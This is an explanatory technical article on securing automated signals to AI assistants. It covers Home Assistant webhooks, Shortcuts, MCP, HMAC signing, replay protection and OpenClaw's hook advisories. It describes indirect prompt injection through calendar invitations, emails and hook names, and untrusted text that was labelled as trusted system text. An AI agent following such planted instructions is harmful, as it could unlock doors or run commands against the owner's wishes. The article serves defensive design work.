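# Forged and compromised input signals to AI assistants: authentication, message schemas and limits on automated action

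## How automated signals reach an AI assistant and how they go wrong

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model, a system that produces text by predicting what comes next, to answer requests and carry out tasks. Besides questions typed by people, many assistants now take signals from devices and other programs. A signal is a message that a device or program produces, without a person writing it, to report an event or a state. For example, a phone may report that its owner has arrived somewhere, a sensor that a door has opened, or a monitoring service that a website is down. An input channel is any route by which data reaches the assistant. The assistant may respond to a signal with a physical action, such as switching on a light, even if nobody is watching.

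A signal can be wrong in several unrelated ways, and a defence against one often does nothing to stop the others. The differences are easiest to see by following a single signal from start to finish.

### One signal, from the phone to the lock

Suppose a household wants the lights on when its owner comes home. The owner's iPhone detects the arrival, and a shortcut, a small program the owner has set up on the phone, sends "arrived home" to a server in the house. The server runs Home Assistant, an open-source home automation program, and passes the message to a language model, which switches on the hall light or unlocks the front door.

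Apple's support page *Travel triggers in Shortcuts on iPhone or iPad* describes an Arrive trigger with two settings: a place, whose boundary the owner sets by dragging a circle on a map, and an optional time range. The trigger detects the phone crossing that boundary, which usually but not always means that a person has come home. The owner can let a shortcut run without confirmation and while the phone is locked, and according to Apple's *Add automations to Shortcuts on iPhone or iPad*, the phone then gives no notice that the shortcut has run. With those settings, a thief who carries the locked phone to the house may well produce a genuine "arrived home" signal. Someone who feeds the phone false positioning signals could do the same. Apple also lists Email and Message among the triggers that can run unattended, so someone may be able to start a shortcut just by writing to the owner.

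Next the shortcut sends its message to a webhook, a web address that accepts messages from other programs and acts on them. In Home Assistant's setup instructions, *Webhook*, the address ends in a hard-to-guess ID, and the server requires no other password or token. The ID therefore works as a shared secret, a value that sender and receiver both know, which shows that a message comes from someone who has it. Anyone who has seen the address, for example in a screenshot or a copied configuration file, can also send "arrived home". The server makes guessing harder by replying "OK" to almost every request, including those to IDs that do not exist.

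By default, the webhook accepts requests only from the home's own network. But a phone that has just crossed the boundary may still be on the mobile network, so an owner who wants the arrival signal to work reliably has a reason to turn the restriction off. The restriction has also failed. Home Assistant published a finding by the security firm Cure53 that outsiders could trigger "local only" webhooks through the project's cloud address. The relay that forwarded these requests marked every one with the address a computer uses for itself, so they all looked local.

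An ordinary automation doesn't use a model. As Home Assistant explains, a trigger starts the automation, which checks its conditions and runs the actions the owner chose beforehand. When an assistant is involved, the server adds the signal's words to the text the model receives. That text already contains a system prompt, the developer's or owner's standing instructions for how the model handles each request. Home Assistant gives owners a field for these instructions, and the list of devices the owner has opened to the assistant takes up space in the same input.

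The contents of the message determine who can add text to the model's input at this point. If the message contains only "arrived home", no outsider can. But a webhook request can hold any data, and the automation can pass that data on. For example, if the owner extends the shortcut to include the evening's first calendar entry, so that the assistant can decide about the heating, whoever sent the invitation for that entry can add text to the model's input.

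Finally, the model acts through a tool call. A tool is a function that software makes available to the model. To call one, the model writes a structured message that names the tool, such as "turn on", and supplies its arguments, such as "hall light". The model only writes this message, and ordinary code reads it and carries it out. Each tool that Home Assistant offers has a name, a plain-language description that helps the model choose it, and a schema for its arguments. The server checks the arguments against the schema, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which may then make another call. Owners' own scripts can also become tools. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* tells owners to write the description carefully, because without it the model can't know when to use the script.

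The argument check is worth having, but "unlock" and "front door" are valid arguments. It cannot tell a wanted unlocking from an unwanted one.

### MCP and the missing person

Many tool calls travel over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic presented in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* as an open standard for connecting AI systems with data sources. Before MCP, each connection between a model and a service needed its own custom code. MCP gives these connections a common format. In an example on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a call is a short web request containing the method "tools/call", the name of a search tool and the search term. MCP's development kits have more than 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

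The Model Context Protocol specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself. It also says that there should always be a human in the loop who can refuse a call. That advice suits a chat window but is poorly suited to the arrival signal, because the shortcut is meant to let the owner come home without having to look at a screen.

How much a call can do depends on which tools the owner has connected. In Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, one set of built-in tools controls only the devices that the owner has made available to voice assistants, while the other can read everything and perform any action on the server. By default, the main connection offers both sets and requires an administrator account. A read-only option is off by default.

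Tool results also return to the model as text, so every tool that fetches something is another input channel. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the path from a user's prompt to the final answer into eight stages and finds that instructions hidden in a service's output could enter at four of them. For example, a model that handles "arrived home" by looking up the calendar reads text written by an invitation's author, just as it would if the shortcut had sent the calendar entry with the signal.

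### Four failures and their defences

Along this path the signal can go wrong in four ways.

| Failure | In the "arrived home" example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Forged sender | An outsider who does not hold the secret gets the server to accept "arrived home" | Authentication: the server demands proof of who sent the message |
| Compromised sender | Someone copies the secret or takes the phone | Rotation, which replaces the secret, and narrow scope, which limits what the secret opens |
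| Stranger's text | The real phone sends the real message with an outsider's calendar entry inside | Schema allowlist: the server rejects everything outside a fixed list of fields and values |
| False fact | The circle on the map is too wide, and the owner is only driving past | Cross-checks against evidence from a different source, and effect limits, which are rules in code on what a signal may change |

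With a bare webhook, the only difference between a forged sender and a compromised one is whether the attacker has a single secret string. Stronger schemes, such as a code that the sender computes from the message and the secret, make forgery harder but do not help once the secret is stolen. The damage then depends on how quickly the owner replaces the secret and how much it gave access to in the meantime.

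Nous Research's manual, *Home Assistant Integration*, describes a plugin that connects the company's AI agent, Hermes Agent, to a home server. The plugin turns changes in the house into short messages and forwards them to the model. In the manual's example, the front-door sensor triggers, and the agent checks the sensor's state, turns on the hall light and notifies the owner. The plugin treats all such events as authorised, on the grounds that a token authenticates the connection and there is no human sender.

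Requiring a token is a reasonable defense against forgery, because an outsider without it cannot pose as the server. But the same token enables both the event feed and the device controls, so a thief who copies it from the settings file can control devices as well as read events. The token also proves only that a message came through the home server. If a faulty sensor wrongly reports that the door has opened, the server will pass on that report over a properly authenticated connection.

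Nous Research limits the plugin's effects by having it refuse calls that would run arbitrary commands on the server or shut it down. These limits protect the house less well than the server, because locks are not among the blocked categories and the manual lists opening a "cover" (Home Assistant's category for both garage doors and blinds) as an available call.

### Why a stranger's text is worse with a model

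Home Assistant's webhook instructions include an automation that forwards the message "Backup finished" from a storage device to the owner's phone. If an outsider put different words in the message, the phone would display those instead. This could mislead the owner, but the automation would still only show a notification.

When a language model replaces a fixed action, the wording of a signal can change what happens next. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that the system prompt and the user's input are both ordinary text, which the application joins before passing it to the model, so the model cannot tell instructions from input by their type. A sentence in a calendar entry arrives in the same stream as the owner's rules. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in data that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Agentic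 AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of injection by attacker, who is the person using the assistant in a direct injection and whoever supplied the outside material in an indirect one, where the user is the victim. Such attacks work on commercial assistants. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), text in a calendar invitation led Google's Gemini to operate appliances in a home.

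Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a careless program runs them. The fix is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database cannot treat the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection has no equivalent fix, because a language model has no separate place for data. It only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. He grants that developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data and training models to give it less weight, but the model still has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Chhabra and colleagues report that attackers who adapted to the defence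 they faced succeeded about half the time against eight different defences. Newer models may resist better, but a lower success rate would still be a weak basis for security.

A schema allowlist can prevent attackers from inserting written instructions into a signal. For example, the server might accept only one field, "event", whose only permitted values are "arrived" and "left". Adding even one free-text field, such as "note", would remove this protection.

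### When the message is genuine and the fact is false

A schema can't detect that an "arrived" message is false. The message can contain an allowed value, come from the owner's phone and carry a valid secret even if the owner is two streets away. This causes trouble when a system treats the message as ground truth, acting on the reported value without further checking.

Deliberate spoofing is one cause of misleading signals, though probably not the most common. A message that the owner has arrived home can be delayed by a bad connection and delivered after they have left again. Someone can also record a genuine message and send it again, which is known as a replay attack. Home Assistant's triggers fire once, when something happens, and don't check whether it is still true later. A phone's estimate of its position has a margin of error, which the message "arrived home" leaves out. *What Breaks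 Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes this as a general weakness in which perception components rarely pass their uncertainty to planning components, so a small early error can grow into a confident wrong action.

Giving the job to a model with a camera does not obviously fix this. For *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers acted out household scenes on video and scored 17 of them as decisions to act or not. Some came in pairs, such as a real fall and a yoga pose. The researchers judged that conventional detectors would have acted in all 17 scenes, though only 3 called for action. The language-model set-ups erred towards not acting, and all nine missed the one real fall. The evidence is thin, because the researchers did not run any conventional detectors. The models were also fairly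 small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The paper's proposal is still sensible. A sensitive physical sensor would raise the alarm, and the model would check for false alarms.

To cross-check the arrival signal, the server might also look for the owner's phone on the home Wi-Fi. This helps if the geofence is badly drawn, but not if the phone is stolen, because a stolen phone would join the Wi-Fi too. An effect limit covers both cases because it works without identifying why the signal is wrong. For example, a rule in ordinary code can let "arrived home" switch on lights but never open a lock, whether the false signal comes from a thief, a planted instruction or a bad location fix. David C recommends this kind of safeguard for prompt injection, arguing that filters on incoming text will sometimes fail.

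Home Assistant's webhook instructions also advise against using a webhook to unlock a lock or open a garage door. But AppleMagazine, introducing "Arriving Home" automations to iPhone owners, lists unlocking doors and disabling alarms among the typical actions.

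## A phone shortcut calling a home server: what a shared secret proves

Home Assistant advises against using webhooks for locks, garage doors, or any automation that is destructive or could create a safety issue. This makes sense because a request proves only that its sender knows the webhook's ID. Webhooks are better suited to low-risk devices, such as a hall light.

An owner who wants stronger proof can have the phone send a secret token with the message or use a secret to compute a code from the message. The address, the token and the code all depend on a shared secret. They differ mostly in how many places that secret passes through, any of which can leak it.

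### A secret in the address

To use a bare webhook, the owner copies its full address, including the ID, into the shortcut. But people and software tend not to keep addresses secret. Web servers, and the relays in front of them, commonly log the address of every request. Home Assistant users also share ready-made automations called "blueprints". The project warns against reusing a webhook ID from a blueprint, since everybody who has seen the blueprint knows the secret.

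When the phone connects over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, an eavesdropper can see which server it contacts but not the ID in the address. Home Assistant owners have to set up HTTPS themselves, though. On a home network without it, anyone who can capture the traffic can read the address and use it from then on.

Using one ID for several automations makes a leak worse, because a single request starts all of them. Sharing an ID can also undo the local-network restriction, because Home Assistant applies the settings of whichever trigger it sets up first. An owner may turn on "local only" for a second automation and still have an address that accepts requests from anywhere on the internet.

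### A token in a header

A bearer token is a shared secret that the sender attaches to each message, and anyone with a copy can use it. It usually travels in a header, a labelled line in a web request that is separate from the address and body. The payments company Stripe, for example, has its customers send an "Authorization" header containing the word "Bearer" and a secret key. The server compares the key with its own copy and refuses the request if they differ.

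This helps by keeping the secret out of ordinary address logs. But anyone who obtains the token can send any message they like, and the server cannot distinguish it from one sent by the phone.

Shortcuts can send a header with a web request through its "Get Contents of URL" action. Apple's *Request your first API in Shortcuts on iPhone or iPad* explains how to choose the type of request and attach a body, but doesn't mention headers. Matthew Cassinelli's *Get Contents of URL*, an entry in an independent catalogue of Shortcuts actions, lists an option to add them. Apple's *API limitations in Shortcuts on iPhone or iPad* says that Shortcuts doesn't support OAuth 2, a login system many services use to issue short-lived tokens. A token in a shortcut is therefore likely to last until somebody replaces it.

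The home server also has to check the header, but Home Assistant's webhook trigger doesn't require one. The owner would need a small program in front of the webhook to check the token and pass valid messages on over the home network. The webhook could then stay restricted to local requests. Every message from the checking program looks local, so that program becomes the only barrier, and a mistake in it would have much the same effect as the cloud relay flaw that Cure53 found.

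### A code computed from the message

An HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) lets the phone prove that it holds the secret without sending it. It relies on a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, in such a way that nobody can feasibly work back from the result to the input. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, defined the code as:

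H(K ⊕ opad, H(K ⊕ ipad, text))

H is the hash function, and K is the secret, padded with zeros to a fixed length. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and the comma joins them end to end. The fixed strings "ipad" and "opad" each consist of one repeated byte. The hash function runs twice, first over one variant of the secret joined to the message, then over another variant joined to the first result.

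For "arrived home", a scheme modelled on Stripe's would work like this:

1. The phone joins the current time, a full stop and the body of the message into one string.
2. It computes the HMAC of that string, using the secret.
3. It sends the time, the code and the body, but not the secret.
4. The server joins the received time and body in the same way and computes the code with its own copy of the secret.
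5. If the two codes match and the time is recent, the server accepts the message.

Someone who intercepts the message and changes "left" to "arrived" can't compute a matching code, usually called a signature. If the connection is unencrypted, they can still read the message and learn when the household comes and goes. The code shows only that whoever made it had the secret. The server also holds the secret, so an intruder who copies it from there can forge valid messages from the phone.

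The server has to compute the HMAC from the exact bytes it received. Programs usually convert an incoming message into an internal form, and converting it back may change the spacing or the order of the fields. Either change would leave the meaning intact but produce a completely different HMAC, so the server would reject a genuine request. *Validating webhook deliveries*, the code-hosting company GitHub's instructions for receiving its signals, warns that a proxy between sender and receiver can cause the same failure. Checking the raw bytes first also keeps strangers' messages from reaching the rest of the program.

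GitHub also tells developers never to compare the two codes with the ordinary "equals" operator. An ordinary comparison may stop at the first character that differs, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first few characters are right. An attacker who could measure this difference could work out the signature for a forged message one character at a time. GitHub's signatures have 64 characters with 16 possible values each, so this would take at most 1,024 guesses, if every measurement were perfect, instead of up to 2^256. Network delays make the measurements hard in practice. Developers can prevent this attack with one call to a constant-time comparison function, which takes equally long wherever the codes differ.

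The code around the check matters just as much. In one of Stripe's Ruby examples, a failed signature check prints a warning and sets an error status, but the code as printed then goes on to handle the forged event. A later example on the same page exits when the check fails.

### Replay

A signature doesn't stop a replay attack. Someone who captures a signed "arrived home" message could resend it the next day, when the house is empty, and the signature would still be correct. With a secret address or a bearer token, this attack hardly matters, because anyone who captures the message also has the secret and can write new messages.

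GitHub computes its signature from the secret and the message contents, and its instructions don't mention a timestamp. A receiver that checks only the signature would therefore accept a resent copy of an old delivery until the secret changes.

Stripe includes the time in the signed string, so an attacker can't change the time without invalidating the signature. By default, Stripe's software accepts a difference of up to five minutes between that time and the server's clock, so both clocks have to be roughly right. Setting the tolerance to zero turns the time check off entirely instead of making it as strict as possible.

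Five minutes is still long enough for some attacks. A second copy of a message that sets a light to "on" does nothing, but a second copy of one that toggles a garage door could open the door again just after the owner has closed it.

A sequence number solves this problem. The phone gives each message a number and includes it in the signed string, and the server rejects any message whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. This also handles some delays that no attacker caused. If "arrived" is message 41 and "left" is message 42, and 42 reaches the server first, the server discards the late "arrived". The phone has to remember its count, and restoring it from an old backup could make it reuse old numbers, which the server would reject.

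With a one-time value, the phone instead puts a random string into each signed message, and the server keeps a list of the strings it has seen and rejects repeats. If the server also enforces a time window, the list only has to go back as far as the window. Stripe recommends a similar check because its system sometimes delivers the same event twice. It tells receivers to log each event's ID and skip any they have already processed. Receivers can't rely on the order of events instead, because Stripe doesn't guarantee it.

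The server can also choose the one-time value. The phone first asks for a fresh random string and then signs it together with the message. This needs no clock on the phone, but it adds a second exchange over a mobile connection that may be poor.

### Whether Shortcuts can sign a message

Shortcuts doesn't appear to have an HMAC action. According to Matthew Cassinelli's *Generate Hash*, the built-in hash action offers four hash functions, including SHA-256, which Stripe and GitHub use in their HMACs. The action takes an input but has no field for a secret.

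Running that action twice doesn't produce a standard HMAC either, because the action returns its result as text, while the outer step of an HMAC needs the raw bytes of the inner result. An owner may be able to convert the text to bytes with further actions, but that would be awkward to build and maintain just to control a hall light.

Joining the secret to the front of the message and hashing the result once is weaker than using an HMAC. With SHA-256, an attacker who has seen one valid code and knows the length of the secret can add text to the end of the message and compute a valid code for the longer version, without knowing the secret. In *Keying Hash Functions for Message Authentication*, Bellare, Canetti and Krawczyk (1996) complained that the methods then in use were mostly ad hoc and lacked a sound security analysis. They designed HMAC to be provably secure if the underlying hash function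 has certain reasonable properties.

An owner who wants signatures therefore probably needs another app on the phone to compute them. Without one, the practical choice is to send a long random token in a header over HTTPS and have a program on the server check it. That seems good enough for lights and heating. HTTPS already stops eavesdroppers from reading the token, so the main added risk is that something on the server's side records the headers, including the token.

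### Where the secret ends up

| What the attacker has | Secret address | Bearer token | HMAC over time and body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted traffic | The secret, and so any message | The secret, and so any message | One genuine message, which works until the replay check rejects it |
| A leaked server log | Usually the secret | The secret, if the log includes headers | At most some old signatures |
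| A shared copy of the shortcut | The secret, unless the owner removed it | The secret, unless the owner removed it | The secret, if the shortcut contains it |
| The phone, locked | A genuine "arrived home", by carrying it to the house | The same | The same |
| The phone, unlocked | The secret | The secret | The secret, unless a separate app keeps it unreadable |

The HMAC does better in the first two rows because they concern the message after it leaves the phone. It offers no advantage against someone who has the phone or the shortcut.

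An early edition of Apple's *Request your first API in Shortcuts* has the user paste a weather service's secret key into a "Text" action, one of the shortcut's steps. Anyone who can open the shortcut for editing can read the key.

If the owner keeps shortcuts in iCloud, the secret is stored there too. Apple's *iCloud data security overview* explains that Apple encrypts shortcuts but holds the keys by default. If the owner turns on Advanced Data Protection, only the owner's trusted devices hold the keys. Apple always gives saved passwords this stronger protection, but a secret pasted into a shortcut gets only the protection that applies to shortcuts.

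Sharing the shortcut is probably the easiest way to expose the secret. If the owner sends a friend an iCloud link to the arrival shortcut, the friend can add the whole shortcut to their own collection with a tap. The owner can also share it as a file. Apple's *Share shortcuts on iPhone or iPad* says that if the owner lets anyone run the file, Apple also receives a copy, to guard against tampering. The stricter setting lets only people who have the owner in their contacts run the shortcut, but Apple doesn't describe it as removing anything from the contents.

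The owner can keep the secret out of a shared shortcut by attaching an "import question" to the field that contains it. The phone then clears that field from the shared copy and asks the recipient to fill in their own value. Apple's *Add import questions to shared shortcuts on iPhone or iPad* gives addresses, phone numbers and playlist names as examples of what to protect this way, so the owner has to realise that a web address or a line of random characters also needs protecting. An owner who later notices that they shared the secret can stop sharing the link, but a friend who has already added the shortcut presumably still has a copy, so the only reliable remedy is a new secret.

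### How long guessing takes

An attacker who can't steal the secret can try to guess it. Suppose the secret is a six-digit code and the server allows 20 guesses a minute. Trying all million codes takes about 35 days, and on average the attacker succeeds in half that time. If the limit applies separately to each sender's address, an attacker with 100 addresses needs at most about eight hours. Without any limit, an attacker making 1,000 guesses a second could try every code in about 17 minutes.

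A random 128-bit token, written as 32 hexadecimal characters, is long enough that the rate limit no longer matters for security. It has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Trying them all would take around 3 × 10^31 years at 20 guesses a minute, and about 10^22 years even at a billion guesses a second.

This holds only if the token is random. If an owner replaces Home Assistant's generated ID with "arrived-home-hall-light", the secret is long, but someone might well guess it. Home Assistant answers "OK" even to requests for IDs that don't exist, so the response doesn't reveal which guess was right, but a correct guess still switches on the light.

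An HMAC makes a weak secret more dangerous in one respect, because an attacker who has captured a message can try secrets on their own computer, without contacting the server, until one reproduces the signature. An ordinary laptop can test all one million six-digit codes within seconds. Krawczyk and colleagues strongly discourage secrets shorter than the hash function's output, so the minimum for SHA-256 is 32 random bytes.

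### One secret per device

If two phones and a tablet share one secret, the owner can't cut off a stolen phone without also changing the secret on the other devices. Giving each device its own secret avoids this. In Home Assistant, the owner can add three webhook triggers to the same automation, each with a different ID, and delete the missing phone's trigger. This has to be done on the server, because deleting the shortcut from the owner's other devices doesn't stop a thief who has already copied the address.

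Stripe also creates a separate signing secret for each address that receives its events. When a customer replaces a secret, the old one can expire immediately or keep working for up to 24 hours, during which Stripe signs each event with both. During a routine change, this overlap lets the owner update the receiving server without missing events, but after a theft it would give the thief up to another day to use the old secret.

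Replacing secrets routinely guards against leaks that nobody has noticed. Krawczyk and colleagues recommend it partly for this reason, but they name no interval because the known attacks on HMAC were too impractical to suggest one. In a household, it probably makes sense to replace the secret when someone loses a device, accidentally shares the secret, or moves out.

In Home Assistant, an old webhook ID can keep working after the owner changes it if the automation fills in the ID from a template, which takes the value from elsewhere in the configuration. The server usually reads that template only when it loads or turns on the automation, so the change can look finished before the owner has reloaded the automation and the new ID has taken effect.

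### A recent signature on an old report

With all of this in place, a valid message shows that someone or something holding that phone's secret sent those exact bytes within the last few minutes. A message from a stolen phone would also have a correct signature, a current time and an unused sequence number, so these checks can't confirm that the phone is with its owner.

A recent signature doesn't mean that the event is recent. If a delivery fails, Stripe retries for up to three days and creates a new timestamp and signature for each attempt. A receiver can therefore get a signature that is seconds old on a report of an event from two days earlier. If a home shortcut lost its connection and retried later, it could likewise send an old "arrived home" report with a new signature. Adding the arrival time to the message body would let the server detect the delay, although the phone supplies that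 time too.

For most new integrations, Stripe recommends "thin" events, which contain little more than a notice that something has changed. The receiver then fetches the current state of the payment or customer account from Stripe. This works well because Stripe keeps that record. A home server has no equivalent record of its owner's location, and if it queries the phone again, the response comes from the same device that sent the first report.

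## OpenClaw's webhooks: a valid token and untrusted text

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its user's machine. Its central program, the Gateway, receives messages from chat apps and other channels and passes them to one or more agents, each a language model with its own instructions, tools and working folder. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, an agent can run any shell command, read and write files, and send messages to people. By default, commands run on the host machine without an approval prompt, so a false signal can do far more harm here than in a house where it only switches on a light.

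Other programs can send signals to OpenClaw through webhooks, which the project calls "hooks". The owner has to turn hooks on and set a bearer token. As with the phone shortcut, anyone with a copy of the token can use it. Unlike the shortcut, OpenClaw passes the sender's text to a model after checking the token, and the model determines what to do in response.

### Wake and agent

OpenClaw's *Inbound webhooks* describes two main entry points. A request to the "wake" address adds a short notice, such as "The sample import completed", to the agent's main session, its continuing conversation. The sender can leave the notice for the next heartbeat, a turn the agent takes without a new message from its user, or ask for an immediate one.

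A request to the "agent" address starts a new run, with the sender's message as the task. The run normally gets a fresh session, so the agent starts without context from earlier conversations. The sender can also choose the model, a time limit, and the chat channel and recipient for the answer. If the sender names no recipient, the result can appear as a notice in the main session, so text from a separate run may still enter the main conversation.

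Many services send messages in their own formats. To accept these, the owner can add more addresses with mappings, which are rules that build a wake or agent request from fields in an incoming message. For example, OpenClaw's ready-made Gmail mapping starts one agent run for each new email.

### What the Gateway checks

As of September 2026, OpenClaw's *Configuration — hooks* says the token must be sent in a header. The Gateway refuses any request with the token in its URL, even if a valid header is also present. This rule keeps the token out of URL logs and is fairly new. In January 2026, when the project was called Clawdbot, OpenClaw's *Webhooks* listed the URL as one of three places for the token. Dated lines in that guide, which OpenClaw (2025) started in December, show that the refusal was introduced on 13 February.

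After 20 attempts with an invalid token within 60 seconds, the Gateway temporarily blocks further invalid attempts from the same client. This also applies to requests from its own machine. Valid requests still get through, so a guesser can't use the limit to lock out a genuine sender. But each valid request resets the count. If a badly configured proxy makes all senders look like one client, each message from a busy monitoring service could give the guesser another 20 tries, though this hardly matters if the token is long and random.

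The body of a request can be up to 256 KiB, which is room for more than 40,000 English words. This protects the server's memory and does nothing against planted instructions, which may need only a sentence. Gmail requests get a larger allowance, because one request can contain many emails:

max(256 KiB, min(32 MiB, 100 × (3 × maxBytes + 8192)))

Here maxBytes is the limit for a single email's text, 20,000 bytes by default, so the allowance comes to about 6.5 MiB.

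The owner can also restrict which agents and sessions a caller may reach. A token holder can choose any agent on the Gateway, including the one with the most powerful tools, unless the owner lists the permitted ones. A session key selects the conversation a request belongs to, and callers can't supply one unless the owner allows it. The owner can then require each key to begin with a given prefix, such as "hook:".

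The two lists are easy to get wrong because an empty agent list blocks every agent, while an empty prefix list allows every prefix.

### Boundary markers and the reader agent

The Gateway wraps each message that arrives through the agent address in markers that label it as external and untrusted. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes a further protection for people who run their own models. Some model servers treat certain strings as control codes that separate the system's text from the user's. An outsider could put those strings in an email to fake the start of a system message, so OpenClaw removes the common ones from outside text before the model reads it.

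This solves only the part of the problem that resembles SQL injection. The model still reads the outside text and may follow instructions in it. OpenClaw recommends strong models as the first layer of defence but tells owners not to rely on them alone. The markers also don't restrict the agent's tools, so if a planted instruction leads the agent to run a command within its normal permissions, the Gateway will allow it.

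OpenClaw therefore suggests a separate reader agent for outside text. The reader has no tools, or only read-only ones, and passes a summary to the main agent. A hijacked reader can't run commands itself, but it can still write a misleading summary, which the main agent will read with all its own tools available.

Several defaults weaken this arrangement:

- Any agent can message any other agent, so the owner has to list the permitted pairs or turn the feature off.
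- An agent with tools can read other agents' sessions unless it runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what it can reach.
- The Gmail setup command connects the mailbox but doesn't create a reader, so strangers' emails go to the default agent if the owner does nothing more.
- Telling a hook not to announce its result doesn't prevent the agent from sending messages with its tools.

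An owner can also switch the markers off, for one mapping or for all Gmail hooks. OpenClaw labels that setting dangerous and suggests it only for short debugging sessions.

Wake notices don't get this treatment. OpenClaw calls a wake notice a trusted notification and tells owners to send only short text they control. Raw emails and documents should go through the agent address, to a restricted reader. Whoever sets up the sending program therefore makes a security decision when choosing the address.

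### Why idempotency keys don't stop an attacker

If a backup service reports a failure and OpenClaw's reply gets lost, the service will probably send the report again. To keep the agent from investigating the same failure twice, the sender can attach an idempotency key, a label of up to 256 characters that stays the same for every attempt. If the Gateway recognises the key, it returns the ID of the original run instead of starting another.

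The Gateway treats a request as a repeat only if the token, address, message and routing also match. It keeps a record of each run until five minutes after the run finishes, with room for 1,000 finished runs, and a restart clears these records. According to OpenClaw, this doesn't guarantee that each event is processed exactly once.

These rules work well for an honest sender with a bad connection. But an attacker who holds the token can start a new run by inventing a new key, omitting the key, or changing one word of the message. Even an exact copy starts a new run once the five minutes are over. Because the sender makes up the key, it proves nothing, unlike the signed timestamps that Stripe uses.

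Wake requests have no such keys. The Gateway merges a repeated notice with the earlier one only if the earlier one is still waiting and is the latest in the queue.

### Access without identity

OpenClaw's reference page states the main limitation: "Hook tokens grant ingress access, not an authenticated sender identity". Ingress here means entry.

A household might use hooks for a phone, a backup service and a program that forwards mail. OpenClaw's settings have a single hook token, so all three senders share it. A mapping can handle messages differently depending on their "source" field, but the sender fills in that field. Someone who copies the token from the backup service can write "phone" there, and the Gateway can't detect this. To cut off the backup service, the owner has to replace the token and give the new one to the other two senders. Giving each device its own secret, as Home Assistant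 allows, would require another program in front of the Gateway.

In earlier wording from 17 March 2026, OpenClaw's *docs(hooks): clarify trust model and audit guidance* told owners to treat token holders as "full-trust callers" for hooks, but added that the content of their messages was still untrusted. The Gateway has no lower class of hook caller, so anyone with the token can do everything that the hooks allow. But a valid token doesn't make the text in a message any safer. An honest backup service, for example, may report a file name that a stranger chose.

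The March wording is blunter about what a thief gains, which helps an owner decide where to store the token. However, "full trust" can easily lead readers to trust the text as well as the caller. The September wording avoids that and includes an instruction to restrict the agent's tools separately.

The March change also extended OpenClaw's security audit, a command that checks an owner's settings. The audit began to warn when hooks could reach every agent, and to report a critical problem when the hook token matched the Gateway's own token, because a leaked hook token would then unlock the Gateway too. By September the Gateway also logged a warning at startup if the token was reused, but it still started.

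### Wake notices in the system channel

In April 2026 OpenClaw published a series of security advisories about hooks. Most concern text that entered through a legitimate route and then gained more authority than it should have had.

The first is in OSV's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026), an entry of 9 April in a public database of flaws in open-source software. The Gateway put the text of authenticated wake requests into the model's input as trusted "System:" text, when it should have added them as untrusted events. The token check worked correctly, but the software then trusted the text because the token was valid.

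This matters because labels are one of the few ways to tell a model how much weight to give a piece of text. An unlabeled sentence from a stranger might have some influence, but a system label makes it look like a notice from the assistant's own software.

An attacker with the hook token could exploit the flaw directly. Mapped wake requests had the same flaw, so an attacker without the token may also have been able to exploit it if the owner had set up a mapping that copied outside text, such as the title of a support ticket, into a wake notice.

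The flaw seems to have come from the original design, since the January guide's sample text for a wake request was "System line". OpenClaw fixed it in April 2026, in version 2026.4.8. The September guide still describes wake text as a trusted notification that the Gateway doesn't wrap, and it doesn't explain how this fits with the April fix. "Trusted" may now describe what the owner ought to send, while the software labels the text as untrusted. Either way, an owner should not put outside text into a wake notice.

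A heartbeat can run with permissions close to the owner's, and OpenClaw is meant to lower them when untrusted content triggered the run. OSV's *CVE-2026-43566* (2026) describes a flaw in versions from 2026.4.7 until the fix in 2026.4.14, in which the code that lowers permissions skipped wake events with untrusted content. The affected versions begin around the time OpenClaw relabelled wake events, so the relabelling may have caused the flaw. To exploit it, an attacker needed a way to send such an event. The flaw is arguably worse than a wrong label, because a label only influences the model, while permissions determine what the software will let the model do.

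### A hook's name and other routes to the same place

An agent request can include a name for the hook, which OpenClaw uses in logs and in the notice that a run has finished. The Gateway put markers around the message but not the name, so an attacker could put instructions in the name and leave the message harmless. Corgea's *Agent hook events could enqueue trusted system events from unsanitized external input* reproduces the advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-43534, in which outside text in details such as the name could become a trusted system event.

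Every hook request needs the token, so a direct attack required a copy of it. But a mapping can also build the hook name from fields in the incoming message, so an outsider who controls one of those fields might not need the token. In version 2026.4.10, OpenClaw began cleaning hook names and marking these events as untrusted before queuing them.

The same mistake turned up in three more places that month. *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026), in GitLab's advisory database, covers the handling of output from background tasks, which OpenClaw fixed in release 2026.4.8. In release 2026.4.9, OpenClaw fixed the handling of output from remote nodes, which are other devices that run commands for the Gateway. The third case involved scheduled jobs triggered by a webhook. These ran in their own sessions, but a report of their output appeared in the main session as trusted system text. GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887*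 (2026) traces this to a missing setting, "trusted: false".

That detail probably explains much of the pattern. If an event counts as trusted unless the code says otherwise, every programmer who adds a new kind of event has to remember the label, and forgetting it creates a security flaw. If events were untrusted by default, forgetting the label would only make the model too cautious about a genuine event, and somebody would likely notice and fix that.

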